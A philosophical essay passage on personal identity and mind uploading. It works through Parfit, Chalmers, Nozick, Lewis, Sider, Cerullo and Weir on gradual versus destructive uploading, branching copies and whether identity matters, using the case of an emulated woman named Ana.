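Chalmers thinks that the pessimist should reject the second premise. Perhaps the half-silicon Daves are essential because they pass Dave's identity from each stage to the next. Similarly, people commonly think that the ship of Theseus is still the same ship after its repairs, even if they took only a few days, but that a matching ship built from scratch would be new. Weber's rule that new parts need time to become old ones explains why the stages matter. Chalmers isn't sure that we can learn much about people from the ship, because whether it is the same ship may only be a question about how to use words, while whether Dave wakes up seems to be more than that. He is reasonably confident that gradual uploading is a form of survival. He is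 unsure about destructive uploading, and although he leans towards optimism, he says that he would hesitate before trying it.

Ana's brain was never half silicon. It was entirely organic when the machines sedated her, and nothing was running when they finished. If the intermediate stages are what preserve identity, she is dead, even though Dave is alive and his brain is no more biological than hers.

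### Is slow replacement any safer?

Wiley and Koene argue that this combination of verdicts is mistaken. To keep the comparison fair, they assume that both methods produce artificial brains that are identical atom for atom. They compare each method with a third, in which tiny devices settle beside all of Dave's neurons, learn what each neuron does, and take over all at once when someone flips a switch.

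One apparent difference between the switch and an ordinary destructive scan is distance, because a scan might lead to a new brain across the room, while the devices are already inside Dave's head. Schneider and Corabi had objected that a person who uploaded would have to jump from brain to computer without passing through the space between. But a device can't occupy the same place as the neuron it replaces. Its centre is between 10 and 100 microns away, so the neuron's job jumps too. Over billions of neurons, these jumps add up to hundreds or thousands of kilometres. Anyone who thinks that Dave survives the short jumps but not a move across the room must either name a distance beyond which he dies or say that he survives partly. If he survives partly, a brain three metres away might be 30% Dave and 70% somebody new, even though it matches a nearer one atom for atom.

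Wiley and Koene then make the same argument about speed. Even slow replacement is fast, since finishing in 100 days would mean replacing 10,000 neurons every second, and finishing in one day would mean replacing a million. If Dave survives at one rate and dies at another, there must again be a cut-off or a blend, and they see no reason to believe in either. No examination of the finished brain could reveal whether he had survived. They prefer the simpler theory that speed makes no difference.

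The complaint against them is that they are repeating the puzzle about heaps. They answer that everyone in that puzzle agrees at the start that a heap differs from a single grain, whereas they dispute that a slow upload and a scan differ in the same way. This is a fair answer to someone who only feels that scans are fatal, but Weber has a reason for thinking so that doesn't depend on the series of cases.

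The argument about distance seems right, and Weber could accept it, since on his account the switch and the scan are both fatal. The argument about speed is weaker, because it assumes that two identical products must have the same status. If a mint and a forger produced banknotes that matched atom for atom, only the mint's would be genuine. Nobody could tell them apart by examining the notes, but a film of the two presses would show the difference. Similarly, speed matters to Weber because it affects whether the new parts ever worked alongside the old ones. Wiley and Koene are right, though, that his view leaves an awkward cut-off or range of unclear cases.

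Wiley and Koene officially conclude only that either both methods preserve the person or neither does. Schneider and Corabi can accept this, since they think both methods kill. Wiley and Koene hope that both preserve the person, and they argue for this by again comparing people to books and songs, which they say remain one thing despite having many copies.

Ana's case needs a further step because her emulation is probably software on an ordinary computer. They stipulated an artificial brain with a physical device for each neuron, though they think a simulation would do just as well.

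### A file that did not come from Ana

Olson imagines that two societies have copies of a detailed scan of Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain, made shortly before he died in 1951. The British society wants to question a replica, because it thinks the man himself has suffered enough for philosophy. The Austrian society wants the real Wittgenstein back, to attract foreign visitors. Olson points out that both societies would have to do the same thing, which is to load the scan and run it. He takes this as a problem for anyone who thinks that uploading moves a person, since there ought to be a difference between bringing a man back and making a copy of him. The pattern theorist can reply that there is no difference here, and that both societies would get Wittgenstein himself, even though the British wanted to spare him.

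Suppose there was no scan. If having a certain organisation makes someone Wittgenstein, then a programmer who typed out the right file by luck would also have brought him back. Similarly, the machines could have destroyed Ana's brain without recording anything and then, while trying out billions of made-up minds, run one that happened to match hers. Ana would wake up on a pure pattern view, but not on the psychological theory, because even its Widest version requires memories that depend on her own experiences.

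Nobody needs to plan for such a coincidence, but it shows how little the scan contributes on the pure view. Ana would survive because a match existed, wherever it came from. If the universe is large enough that a match already exists on some distant planet, then she had nothing to fear from the machines. Very few people about to be scanned could believe that.

A pattern theorist can avoid this by requiring that the later pattern come from the earlier one. He must also allow the pattern to change, because Ana's organisation was different after breakfast from before, and the emulation's would differ from the scanned one as soon as it heard a voice. If being Ana meant having exactly one pattern, she would have lasted only an instant. Kurzweil allows for this by saying that his pattern changes slowly, "in a continuum" from his past self. But a series of gradually changing mental organisations,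 each causing the next, is very nearly what Parfit meant by psychological continuity. Gwern, who favours a psychological pattern view, similarly doubts that it differs in any meaningful way from Walker's theory of types.

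## What if the original lives on for a while, or many copies are run?

In the base case, the machines destroyed Ana's brain and only one emulation ever ran. Suppose instead that they scan her brain through her skull one night while she sleeps, and she wakes up unaware of it. She lives for another ten days, during which she reconciles with her sister after a long quarrel. Then the machines kill her. Later they sell her scan to three buyers, each of whom starts an emulation. Each emulation will say that her name is Ana, but we can call them Bea, Cleo and Dora to tell them apart.

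Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, thinks that scanning a brain would probably take far more resources than copying the resulting software, so emulating one human a hundred times should be cheaper than emulating a hundred humans once each. A zoo that wanted to save money might well run many copies of Ana instead of many different people.

### Ten days that nobody remembers

Parfit tells a similar story about his traveller to Mars. This time a new scanner records the traveller's blueprint without destroying his brain or body, and he talks to his Replica over an intercom. Then he learns that the scanner has damaged his heart and he will die within a few days. The Replica tells him not to worry, because the Replica will look after his children and write the book he had planned. Parfit calls this the Branch-Line Case. The Replica is on the main line, with forty years ahead of him, and the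 man on Earth is on a branch that is about to end.

The Replica feels nothing when the man on Earth pinches himself, and it will feel nothing when his heart fails, so they are plainly two people. In *A Response*, Parfit (1987) grants that most of us would think dying while a Replica lives on is nearly as bad as ordinary death. He thinks it is about as good as ordinary survival, because the Replica will keep the man's character, memories and plans, but he admits that he would find this hard to believe if it happened to him.

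Parfit compares the case where the original lives on for a while with taking certain sleeping pills. *amnesia*, an online page of quotations, reproduces his description of pills he had taken himself. He stays awake for an hour after taking one, and the next morning he remembers nothing of the second half of that hour. During that half-hour he remembers his past, but nobody will ever remember what he is thinking then, so psychologically he is on a branch-line. Yet people who take these pills don't believe that they will die when they fall asleep.

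Bea's last memory is of going to bed on the night of the scan, and she doesn't know that Ana and her sister are friends again. If Bea is Ana, Ana has lost ten days in the way Parfit lost half an hour. Ten days is longer, but Parfit thought a gap of that size hardly mattered. He conceded in *Reasons and Persons* that an old man whose replica had lived separately for forty years would have much less than ordinary survival. On his view, Ana on the tenth day has nearly as much to hope for as she had on the night of the scan.

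But the man who takes the pill wakes up in the same body with the same brain, so anyone who thinks survival depends on the brain or the organism can agree that he is alive and still say that Ana is dead. The comparison shows that forgetting the end of your day isn't death, but it doesn't show that you survive if, after you die, someone starts simulating a person who remembers your life up to last week.

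*Reasons and Persons* also leaves it unclear whether Relation R connects Ana on the tenth day to Bea. Parfit's description of the pill assumes that psychological continuity runs forwards in time, since he says that the man in his last half-hour is continuous with his past but not with his future. *Fission, sameness, and survival* argues that, on Parfit's own specifications, Relation R also holds across branches. A chain of strong connections leads from Ana on the tenth day back to the night of the scan, and another leads from that night forwards to Bea. If a chain can reverse direction in time like this, Ana is R-related to Bea, and Bea to Cleo. The paper concludes that either Parfit's account of identity is circular, Relation R doesn't capture what we ordinarily mean by survival, or talk of people branching is empty.

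A follower of Parfit could insist that chains of psychological connection run only forwards in time. Then none of them leads from Ana's last ten days to anyone alive after her death. Bea is still very like Ana and shares nearly all of her past, and Parfit's followers would have to argue that this is almost as good as waking up tomorrow.

### BioDave and DigiDave

Chalmers turns the survival of the original into an argument against uploading in general. A machine uploaded Dave yesterday without harming him, so now there are two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. BioDave will think of himself as the original and of DigiDave as at best a copy. It seems natural that BioDave keeps Dave's possessions and friends while DigiDave has no claim to them, and the obvious explanation is that BioDave is Dave. The argument runs:

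1. In nondestructive uploading, DigiDave is not identical to Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not identical to Dave in nondestructive uploading, he is not identical to Dave in destructive uploading.
3. Therefore, in destructive uploading, DigiDave is not identical to Dave.

The second premise is plausible because DigiDave could come from the same file and run on the same computer in both cases. The only difference is whether a man is alive somewhere else. If Bea would be a different person from Ana while Ana slept upstairs, it is hard to see how killing Ana could make them the same person.

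Parfit gives a reason to distrust the judgment about Dave's possessions, which supports the first premise. He imagines that he committed a crime before he entered the scanner and that the police catch his Replica, whom he calls Backup. The judge sentences Backup to life because Backup has all the normal psychological connections to the criminal. Backup protests that he can't deserve punishment for something Parfit did before Backup existed. Most people would side with Backup, just as most would refuse DigiDave the keys to Dave's house. Parfit thinks they side with Backup because, like Swinburne, they assume that being the same person is a further fact, and that Backup lacks it. If Parfit is right that no such fact exists, the reaction that supports the first premise rests partly on a mistake.

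Anyone who believes that Ana survived the base case has to reject one of the premises. One reply is that DigiDave is Dave even while BioDave is alive. But BioDave is at least as good a candidate, so he must be Dave too, and it follows that BioDave is DigiDave, although one may now be cheerful and the other miserable. Another reply is that DigiDave is Dave only when there is no BioDave. Chalmers thinks the best reply for optimists about uploading is that Dave divides and survives as both, even if he isn't strictly identical to either. He notes that this leaves an uncomfortable question about whether DigiDave has as much right to the house as BioDave.

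### Why two people can't both be Ana

Killing the original doesn't get rid of the problem if more than one copy runs. Suppose Ana is scanned and killed, and two copies of her, Bea and Cleo, are run. Identity is transitive, so if Bea is Ana and Ana is Cleo, then Bea is Cleo. But Bea could be switched off while Cleo was still running, and nobody can be both switched off and running at the same time. So Bea and Cleo are two people, and at most one of them is Ana. Neither has a better claim to be Ana, because they came from the same file.

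Philosophers usually explain why Bea and Cleo are two people by pointing to contradictions like this one. Demarest, in *Fission May Kill You (But Not for the Reasons You Thought)*, argues that this explanation fails because contradictory properties at one time are neither enough to make two people nor necessary for it. Stories about time travel suggest they aren't enough. A time traveller who visits her younger self is sitting and standing at noon, yet she is one person. Kent's thought experiment helps to show why they aren't necessary. He imagines sealed computers running one emulated life in identical simulated surroundings, each fed the same string of random numbers, so every run is identical. If three buyers did this with Ana's scan, Bea, Cleo and Dora would always have the same thoughts. Kent asks whether running such a life N times, side by side or one after another, is worth N times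 as much as running it once, or about the same. Someone who thinks it is worth only as much as one life may also doubt that there are three people.

Demarest concludes that two descendants are different people simply because the original branched, and she finds it deeply puzzling that branching should matter so much. In any case, emulations would rarely stay identical. If three people each bought an emulation of Ana for company, they would talk to her about different things, and the emulations would diverge within minutes.

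In the 1950s Williams used duplication to attack memory theories of identity. He imagined that a man, Charles, wakes up one day with what seem to be the memories of Guy Fawkes, who tried to blow up the English Parliament in 1605. The memories fit everything historians know and explain things that had puzzled them. The same thing could also happen to Charles's brother Robert. The brothers can't both be Fawkes, or he would be in two places at once, and picking one of them would be arbitrary. Williams thought it best to say that neither is Fawkes and that both have become mysteriously like him. He then asked why we should say that Charles is Fawkes when it happens to Charles alone.

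Williams's argument applies to the base case. The machines could have started a second emulation. If they had, neither would have been Ana, so by that argument the one they did start wasn't Ana either. Unlike Chalmers's argument, this doesn't require Ana to be alive, but it does assume that whether Bea is Ana depends only on facts about Bea and Ana. That principle is hard to maintain, though it looks obvious.

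### A brain in two halves

Some people live on after surgeons remove half of their brain to stop severe seizures. Parfit, like Swinburne, imagines surgeons dividing a brain between two bodies. In Parfit's version, the brain is his own, and the bodies belong to his two brothers, whose brains are fatally injured. Both patients wake up believing they are Parfit. Philosophers call cases like this fission.

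Parfit might be one of the patients, the other, both or neither. Choosing one is arbitrary, and he can't be both, because identity is transitive and the two patients are different people. But it is also strange to say that he died, because most people would say he had survived if the surgeons had transplanted one half of his brain and destroyed the other. Parfit (1993) points out in *The Indeterminacy of Identity* that his relation to that single survivor would be intrinsically the same as his relation to each of the two. If he dies when both operations work, then the surgeons could have saved him by destroying half his brain. Parfit took this as a reason to deny that identity is what matters.

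Fission is also a problem for many views of survival that have nothing to do with computers. Someone who thinks that Ana was her brain can deny that any of the three emulations is Ana, but must still say what happens to her if surgeons divide that brain. Williams's own requirement of bodily continuity faces the same question, because a body could in principle split as an amoeba does. Williams answered that anyone who traced the whole history of a body would discover the split, whereas examining Charles's life would not show whether Robert exists. That is a real difference, and Bea is like Charles in this respect, because she could not learn about Cleo by examining herself.

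### Forbidding branches

The simplest way to maintain that Ana survives in the base case is to keep the condition in Parfit's Psychological Criterion that rules out rivals. On this view, a single emulation would be Ana, but if the machines ran three, none of them would be, and Ana would have ceased to exist.

Suppose that Bea has been running for a year as the only emulation of Ana, and then a technician on another planet starts Cleo from a copy of the file. If Ana survives only when she has no rival successors, then either Bea stops being Ana at that moment, although nothing has happened to her, or she never was Ana, although she had no rival until then. Michael Cerullo, who defends a theory on which people can branch, raises a similar problem about fission. Suppose surgeons wake one half of a patient's brain and keep the other frozen. It would be odd if the waking patient were not who he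 thinks he is merely because somebody could thaw the other half, and just as odd if he stopped being that person once they did. Ana's archived scan is like the frozen half, so a defender of the no-rival condition has to decide whether an unopened file counts as a rival.

The condition gives an even worse result if the machines start Bea while Ana is still alive. Bea and the woman eating breakfast in Ana's kitchen are both continuous with the Ana who went to bed on the night of the scan. Read strictly, the condition implies that neither of them is that Ana, so somebody could end Ana's life by starting a program in another building. That is hard to believe about the woman in the kitchen. The natural repair is to say that she is Ana because she has a better claim than Bea.

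### The closest continuer

Robert Nozick made that repair into a theory, on which someone later is Ana if they continue her closely enough and more closely than anyone else does. His example is the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers whom the Nazis drove out of Austria. Suppose it had twenty members, and three of them reached Istanbul, kept meeting, and heard that all the others were dead. They could reasonably say that they were now the Vienna Circle. Suppose they then learn that nine other members had reached America and kept meeting there. The American group is the Vienna Circle, and the three in Istanbul turn out to be an offshoot.

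In Chalmers's story, the closest continuer is BioDave if he is alive and DigiDave if he isn't. So the closest-continuer theorist rejects the second premise of the argument against uploading, and accepts that Ana keeps her identity at breakfast. Chalmers adds that some will find it unacceptable for survival to depend on outside facts of this kind. Nozick accepted this, and thought that identity works this way in general, for ships and clubs as well as people.

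It is easier to accept this for clubs. If a bomb had killed all nine Americans in 1946, we might call the Istanbul group the Vienna Circle again. Ana's ten days create the same situation. While she is alive, a Bea who was already running would be somebody else. Once the machines have killed Ana, Bea is the best remaining candidate for being her. It would be remarkable if killing Ana turned Bea into Ana. Someone might avoid this by measuring closeness over whole lives, so that Bea was Ana all along if she went on to live for fifty years. But then the woman who made up with Ana's sister was not Ana and had no way of knowing it.

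Ties are also a problem for the theory. Three perfect copies tie, so none of them is Ana. But if a copying error had removed a few memories from both Cleo's and Dora's files, Bea would be the closest and Ana would survive as her. The theory therefore implies that a buyer could save Ana's life by damaging two of the three copies, which even its supporters should find embarrassing.

### People who overlap

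David Lewis gave up the assumption that only one person went to bed on the night of the scan, which let him keep the principle that other people can't affect whether Bea is Ana. He thought that people are made up of short-lived stages and extend through time as roads extend through space. Two roads can share a stretch before they diverge. On this view, Bea, Cleo and Dora are three people who shared all their stages up to the scan. A fourth person, who got up the next morning and lived for ten more days, shared those stages too. None of the four is identical to any other, so there is no conflict with transitivity.

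It sounds absurd that four people shared Ana's body at her wedding. Lewis replied that we needn't count them separately. If an infirm man asks how many roads he must cross to reach his destination, and two roads share the stretch in front of him, the helpful answer is one. In the same way, we can count one person in Ana's body. But on Lewis's view, the number of distinct people there still depends on how many copies were made long afterwards.

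Lewis's theory has a bleak consequence for the ten days. On the night of the scan, all four people share the thought "I hope I live to be old", and it may come true for three of them. On the tenth day, only one of them is in the house with the machines. Bea, Cleo and Dora once shared a life with her, but they are other people, and their futures are not hers.

Theodore Sider also starts from stages, but he says that a person is a single stage. Ana was once a child because the present stage has the right relation to an earlier stage that was a child, and she will be Bea if it has that relation to a later stage of Bea. Because this relation isn't identity, one stage can have it to several later ones. On the night of the scan, it is true that Ana will be Bea, that she will be Cleo and that she will be Dora, and we can still count one person in her bed rather than four. Patrone (2017), in *Parfitians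 as exdurantists*, argues that anyone who agrees with Parfit that identity doesn't matter in survival should adopt this kind of view.

The drawback is that, strictly speaking, nothing that is Ana now existed yesterday or will exist tomorrow. Sider can still say that Ana remembers her wedding and will die one day, because he explains these sentences by relations between stages. He has more trouble with counting people over time. Somebody who asks how many people have lived in a house since 1950 doesn't want the number of stages, and Sider conceded that such sentences must be about whole lives. Some readers will also feel that he lets Ana survive as a program only by weakening what it takes to survive at all, even from one hour to the next.

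### Letting a person branch

Cerullo complains that philosophers rule out branching by stipulation. He defines personal identity as whatever keeps consciousness going, so he asks whether Ana will wake up in the computer. He argues that a person's consciousness continues in any later person who has at least half of their psychological structure and has been switched on. He chose half because patients survive the loss of half a brain. On this theory, Ana wakes up as each of Bea, Cleo and Dora. He admits that this is hard to imagine and compares it to four-dimensional space, which physicists can describe but not picture.

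He thinks real patients already branch. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting most of the connections between the halves of the brain, and tests afterwards seem to show two centres of consciousness, each continuing the old one. But people disagree about how many conscious subjects these patients have.

Cerullo also has an argument like the one about Joe. Suppose the machines replace Ana's neurons with devices and then restore the neurons, with each switch taking less than 30 milliseconds, too fast for anyone to notice. If replacing her brain ended one person and started another, new people would keep appearing halfway through a thought and finding that they hadn't experienced its beginning. Yet Ana would go on talking normally. Cerullo finds this as hard to believe as Chalmers finds Joe. Critics can reply that each new person would think she had experienced the beginning, because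 she would remember it, which is what people who think that copies are new people say about Bea.

Cerullo prefers destructive uploading, because a nondestructive upload leaves behind a biological branch that will age and die in the ordinary way. On this view, the machines did Ana no favour by sparing her for ten days. If they had destroyed her brain on the first night, every branch of her would have woken up in a computer. Instead, one branch had ten good days before the machines killed her.

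Keith Wiley defends branching in another essay for Carboncopies, about people who stay awake while a machine scans them without harming them. He challenges the seemingly obvious view that such a person stays in her body because her stream of consciousness never breaks. He argues that appeals to an unbroken stream conflict with how doctors and the public treat real patients whose brain activity has dropped very low. In *Branching Is Not a Bug; It’s a Feature*, Walker uses his distinction between types and tokens to allow branching and applies it to legal and moral responsibility. If Bea and Cleo are both tokens of one type, a court might hold both answerable for what Ana did before the scan, and Backup would presumably lose his appeal.

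The philosopher William Bauer objects that Cerullo hasn't justified branching identity and that it explains the cases no better than Parfit's view does. Cerullo accepts that Bea and Cleo become separate selves as soon as their experiences differ, so each can be the same person as Ana without being the same person as the other. But identity is transitive, so the relation he describes isn't identity. It is very close to Relation R, which also holds between Ana and each of her copies. Cerullo says that he differs from Parfit because Parfit denied the existence of conscious experience. Parfit didn't deny it. He thought that a life consists of experiences and their connections, and he left open whether experiences are physical. Bauer therefore seems right that Parfit had already said most of what is plausible in the theory.

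All the answers in the table except Williams's rest on the assumption that a person can survive in a computer through psychological links. They differ only on what happens when those links divide.

| Answer | One copy, run after a destructive scan | Three copies run together after a destructive scan | A copy run while Ana still lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams: the body must continue | The copy is only like Ana, who is dead | All three are only like Ana, who is dead | The woman in Ana's body is Ana, and the copy is someone else |
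| No branching allowed | The copy is Ana | None of them is Ana, who has ceased to exist | Read strictly, neither the copy nor the woman in Ana's body is Ana |
| Nozick: closest continuer | The copy is Ana | None is Ana if they tie; otherwise the closest one is | The woman in Ana's body is Ana, and the copy is someone else |
| Lewis: shared stages | The copy is Ana | Three people shared Ana's life until the scan, and each lives on as one copy | Two people shared Ana's life until the scan; one stays in the body and the other lives on as the copy |
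| Sider: stage view | Ana will be the copy | Ana will be each of the copies | On the night of the scan, Ana will be the woman in her body and will also be the copy |
| Cerullo: branching identity | Ana wakes up as the copy | Ana wakes up as all three | Ana continues in both, and they then become separate selves |

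## If the simulation is not the same person, has anything important been lost?

Suppose the emulation is conscious, remembers Ana's life and carries out her plans, but is somebody else. Ana has then ceased to exist, and most people would say that she has lost everything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics*, the history of philosophical work on personal identity implied until quite recently that identity grounds our practical concerns about people, but Parfit denied this.

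Parfit wanted to know what gives us a special reason to care about one future person's pains and pleasures, beyond the reason we have to care about anyone's, which is a separate question from what makes a life good. In *The Unimportance of Identity*, he imagines someone who would choose agony on any other day over mild pain on a future Tuesday. That is irrational, because a pain is no worse for falling on a Tuesday. He then asks whether the fact that a pain will be mine is a better reason to care about it. Most people say yes, but Parfit disagrees.

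### Two successful operations

His best-known argument uses the operation in which surgeons divide his brain between his two brothers' bodies. It runs like this:

1. Parfit would survive if the surgeons moved one half of his brain into a new body and destroyed the other half.
2. So his relation to the man who woke up would contain everything that matters in ordinary survival.
3. If the surgeons saved both halves, he would have exactly the same relation to each of two men.
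4. So his relation to each of them would still contain everything that matters.
5. But he would be neither man, because one person can't be two people and nothing favours one of them over the other.
6. So identity is not what matters.

The first step is plausible, since people do live on with half a brain, and the argument depends mostly on the fourth. Anyone who rejects the fourth has to say that a second successful operation would turn Parfit's prospect of ordinary survival into something like death. "How could a double success be a failure?" he asks. He compares this attitude to that of a patient who hears that a drug will double his remaining years and regards taking it as death. The extra years after division are lived at the same time, but they are still years of life.

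A defender of identity can reply that division takes away the uniqueness of Parfit's relation to a future person. Parfit answers that personal identity is Relation R plus uniqueness, the fact that R holds between him and just one future person. He allows that uniqueness may have some value. The two men who result from division might find each other uncanny, they would both want to write the same book, and neither could have the undivided attention of the woman he loved. Division could also have advantages, since one man could become a novelist and the other a philosopher. These differences make division somewhat worse or better than ordinary survival, but they don't make it resemble dying. If uniqueness adds so little, most of the value of personal identity must come from R.

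Parfit meant to refute the view that what matters is being identical with someone who is alive at the later time. Gustafsson (2018), in *The Unimportance of Being Any Future Person*, thinks that the argument as Parfit gives it fails to do this, and develops it so that it succeeds.

Even a successful version of Parfit's argument doesn't settle Ana's case. Each brother has half of Parfit's living brain, so someone who thinks the brain is what matters can accept all six steps and still hold that Ana lost everything that matters. The argument shows that what matters can be preserved without identity, but Parfit needs a further argument to show that it is preserved when machines destroy a brain and run a program.

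### Empty questions

He finds it in reductionism, the view that there is nothing more to a person than a brain, a body and a series of connected thoughts, experiences and other events. Reductionists needn't deny that there are people. If you know that several trees are growing together on a hill, and a friend tells you there is a copse there, you learn nothing new about the hill, though the copse is real. Likewise, somebody who knew everything about Ana's brain, the scan, the emulation and the connections between them would know everything that had happened. If they then asked whether the emulation was Ana, they would be asking how to describe what had happened.

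Parfit calls such questions empty and argues that some of them have no answer. He imagines surgeons who replace a proportion of his cells, all at once, with exact duplicates. If they replace none, he wakes up, and if they replace all, many people would say that the person who wakes up is a replica. If there were always an answer to whether he survives, then somewhere in between, replacing a few more cells would have to make the difference between life and death. Nobody could ever find that point, because the patient would claim to be Parfit every time. Parfit concludes that in the middle cases it is neither true nor false that he survives.

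Some empty questions have a best answer, but it is only the best of several descriptions of the same events. When the French Socialist Party split in 1881, people could know exactly what had happened without deciding whether the old party still existed. Parfit thinks that if he divided into two men, the best description would be that he is neither of them. He adds that this way of dying is about as good as ordinary survival.

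Parfit doesn't think every hard question about minds is empty. If an insect wriggles after an injury, we may know all about its nerves and still not know whether it is in pain, and he finds it incredible that this could be a matter of wording. So on his view, whether Ana's emulation is conscious is a real question, but whether it is Ana is an empty one once we know the other facts. Many readers will feel that something must still be undecided, and Parfit challenges them to say how the two possibilities would differ. Swinburne can say that it depends on where Ana's soul went. Someone who doesn't believe in souls has much less to offer. Olson can point out that the organism died, but Parfit already includes that among the known facts and asks whether it matters in itself.

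Parfit tests this with a patient whose brain cells all have a fatal defect. In one version, surgeons perform a hundred operations, each replacing a hundredth of the brain with healthy duplicates. In the other, they remove all the old parts before inserting any new ones. Someone who thinks survival requires the same brain will say the patient lives in the first version and dies in the second. Yet only the order of the work differs. Nobody would care about the order for its own sake, so Parfit concludes that nobody should care about it just because it determines whether the patient is the same person. Weber could object that in the gradual version each new part spends time working alongside old ones. That is a real difference, but it is hard to see why it should matter to the patient, since someone with the same mental life wakes up either way.

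Parfit thinks the brain matters only because it carries Relation R. He compares preferring to keep one's own brain to wanting to keep one's original wedding ring rather than accept an exact copy. The wish isn't irrational, but giving up a great deal for it would be. If he is right, Ana loses little in the base case. He was writing about a replica with a living body, though, and he required that body to be similar enough to the original for all the psychological connections to hold. An emulation without even a simulated body would not meet that requirement.

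### Johnston's reply

The philosopher Mark Johnston argues that Parfit reasons in the wrong direction. Parfit concludes that because the details don't matter, what they add up to doesn't matter either. Johnston calls this an Argument from Below and proposes an Argument from Above instead. If it matters that Ana goes on living, then her brain activity matters too, because her living partly consists in it, even if nobody would care about neurons firing for its own sake.

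Parfit responds with the case of someone who is permanently unconscious but whose heart still beats. The heartbeat does this person no good, and Parfit thinks it follows that being alive does him no good either. Someone who reasoned from above could say that being alive is good, and therefore so is the heartbeat. Parfit seems right about this patient. But the example favours him, because many people already doubt that life without consciousness is worth having, while far fewer doubt that it matters whether they will exist tomorrow.

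Johnston also objects that Parfit's method would imply that nothing matters, if everything consists in facts about particles and no fact about particles matters by itself. Parfit replies that he had in mind a closer relation than the one between particles and everything else. Someone who understood the word "person" and knew the facts about psychological and physical continuity could work out who was who, but nobody could work out the important facts about a person just from the movements of particles and an understanding of the relevant words. With this reply, Parfit avoids the conclusion that nothing matters, as long as identity really is only a matter of how we apply a concept. *Parfitian or Buddhist Reductionism?* instead defends the argument by adopting the more radical reductionism of certain Buddhist philosophers. Some Buddhist texts hold that there are really no persons, only bodies,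 thoughts and experiences, whereas Parfit himself thought we should admit that we exist.

Johnston agrees that Parfit should care about both of the men who result from his division, but he regards this as a reasonable extension of self-concern to a bizarre case, which doesn't show that identity never matters. That may be a sufficient answer for most people, since they will never be divided. It is less useful to Ana, whose own case is bizarre, and it isn't obvious that Johnston's extension would cover her case. Parfit fails to be either man only because there are two of them, whereas if the emulation isn't Ana, the reason is that her body and brain are gone.

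### Should Ana fear what happens to the emulation?

On the evening before the scan, Ana's captors tell her that a buyer intends to torture the emulation. Parfit distinguishes two views a reductionist might take of her fear. On the Moderate Claim, Relation R gives us a reason for special concern about the future. Ana then has about as much reason to dread the buyer as she would have to dread being tortured in her own body next week. If she can't stop the sale, she even has a selfish reason to hope the scan fails. On the Extreme Claim, no one has a reason for special concern about the future. Ana should still object to the torture, as she should to a stranger's, but she has no further reason to be afraid.

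The Extreme Claim would bring her little comfort, because it applies just as much to torture in her own body. Hardly anyone who accepted it about emulations would stop trying to avoid future pain in their own body. But Parfit thought it defensible either to claim or to deny that R gives us a reason for special concern, and he said he had no argument that refuted either view.

Anticipation is the hardest part. Parfit notes that he may care about his child's pain more than his own but can't fearfully anticipate it, and that he wouldn't look forward to his Replica's life even if he knew the Replica would take up his life where he had left off. This sounds like an admission that something important is missing, but he goes on to suggest that this kind of anticipation may have no ground even in ordinary life, and that it rests on an illusion about what we are. If Ana asks whether she can expect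 to feel the buyer's instruments, Parfit would say that she is only asking whether the emulation will be her. She already knows that a woman will wake up, remember the sedative and be in agony, and on his view there is nothing else to find out.

The Moderate Claim may allow Ana to care less about later parts of the emulation's life. On the first morning, the emulation has as many links to her as she would have had to herself after a night's sleep. After several simulated decades it would have far fewer. Parfit argues that because these links are part of what gives us reason to care, it can be rational to care less as they weaken. He applies this to a boy who takes up smoking and hardly minds that it may kill him fifty years later. But he thinks the boy acts wrongly, because we should call it morally wrong to do to one's future self what it would be wrong to do to someone else. Similarly,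 Ana might have less to fear if a buyer put off the torture for forty years, but the buyer would be just as cruel.

On the account Peter Unger gives in a 1990 book on identity and value, the scanned person needn't fear for herself at all. He separates a person's distinctive psychology, such as her memories and character, from her core psychology, which is roughly the basic capacity for experience, simple reasoning and intention. Nearly everybody has much the same core. Unger thinks a person survives only if whatever physically realises her core psychology continues with enough continuity, and that otherwise most of what matters in survival is lost. His test is how much pain you would accept now to spare the later person far worse pain. Most people would accept a good deal of pain to protect their own body after total amnesia, but Unger expects them to accept much less for a duplicate built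 from a recording.

This fits the victim in Williams's story, who still dreads torture after learning that he will lose his memory first. It also explains why Ana might not care about a copy of her memories. But the results of such tests depend on how we describe the case, and Ana's fear would change with her captors' wording. Parfit would add that if a brain matters because it supports experience, then anything else that supports the same experience should be just as good. Unger has to insist that this particular brain matters, although nearly everyone's brain has the same capacities. Some people will find that obvious when they think about their own pain, and it is hard to argue them out of it.

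### The dilemma for transhumanists

Some transhumanists hope to escape ageing and death by uploading. Weir (2024), in *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (*Philosophy*), argues that their case depends on two incompatible views of identity. They explain why uploading is desirable by appealing to the ordinary wish to go on living. Weir's example is Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia", which is written as if from the reader's "Possible Future Self". He agrees with Parfit that this wish makes full sense only if identity is a deep further fact. But transhumanists explain why uploading would work by saying that a person is a pattern of memories and dispositions, which is a reductionist view. Weir concludes that if uploading could preserve you, your survival matters much less than you thought, and that if it does matter that much, nobody has a good reason to think uploading would preserve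 you.

The second half of the dilemma looks secure. On the further-fact view, nobody can tell where the fact goes. Weir considers Chalmers's argument about Dave, whose surgeons replace 1% of his brain at a time, and replies that he himself could probably survive having 1% of his brain replaced by a Lego brick, but not 100%. Unlike Lego, Chalmers's circuits do the work of the neurons, but Weir points out that this helps only if doing the same work preserves the person, which is what Chalmers set out to prove. Weir also doubts that a superintelligent AI could settle the matter, since more computing power doesn't help anyone detect souls. So if the machines in the takeover scenario assured Ana that she would wake up, their intelligence would give her no reason to believe them.

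The first half is weaker. Ernest Sosa, who criticises Parfit much as Johnston does, imagines a man who loves cubes but doesn't care whether things have six square faces. When he learns this is all a cube is, he should start to value six square faces rather than give up cubes. Weir answers with someone who prizes amethyst because she thinks it magically prevents drunkenness. When she learns it is ordinary violet quartz, she may reasonably lose interest. Whether our concern for ourselves is like hers depends on whether it rests on a false belief. Parfit thinks most of us half believe in something like a soul. But people who have never believed in souls also save for retirement, and if they would still do so after reading Parfit, they are more like the man who loves cubes.

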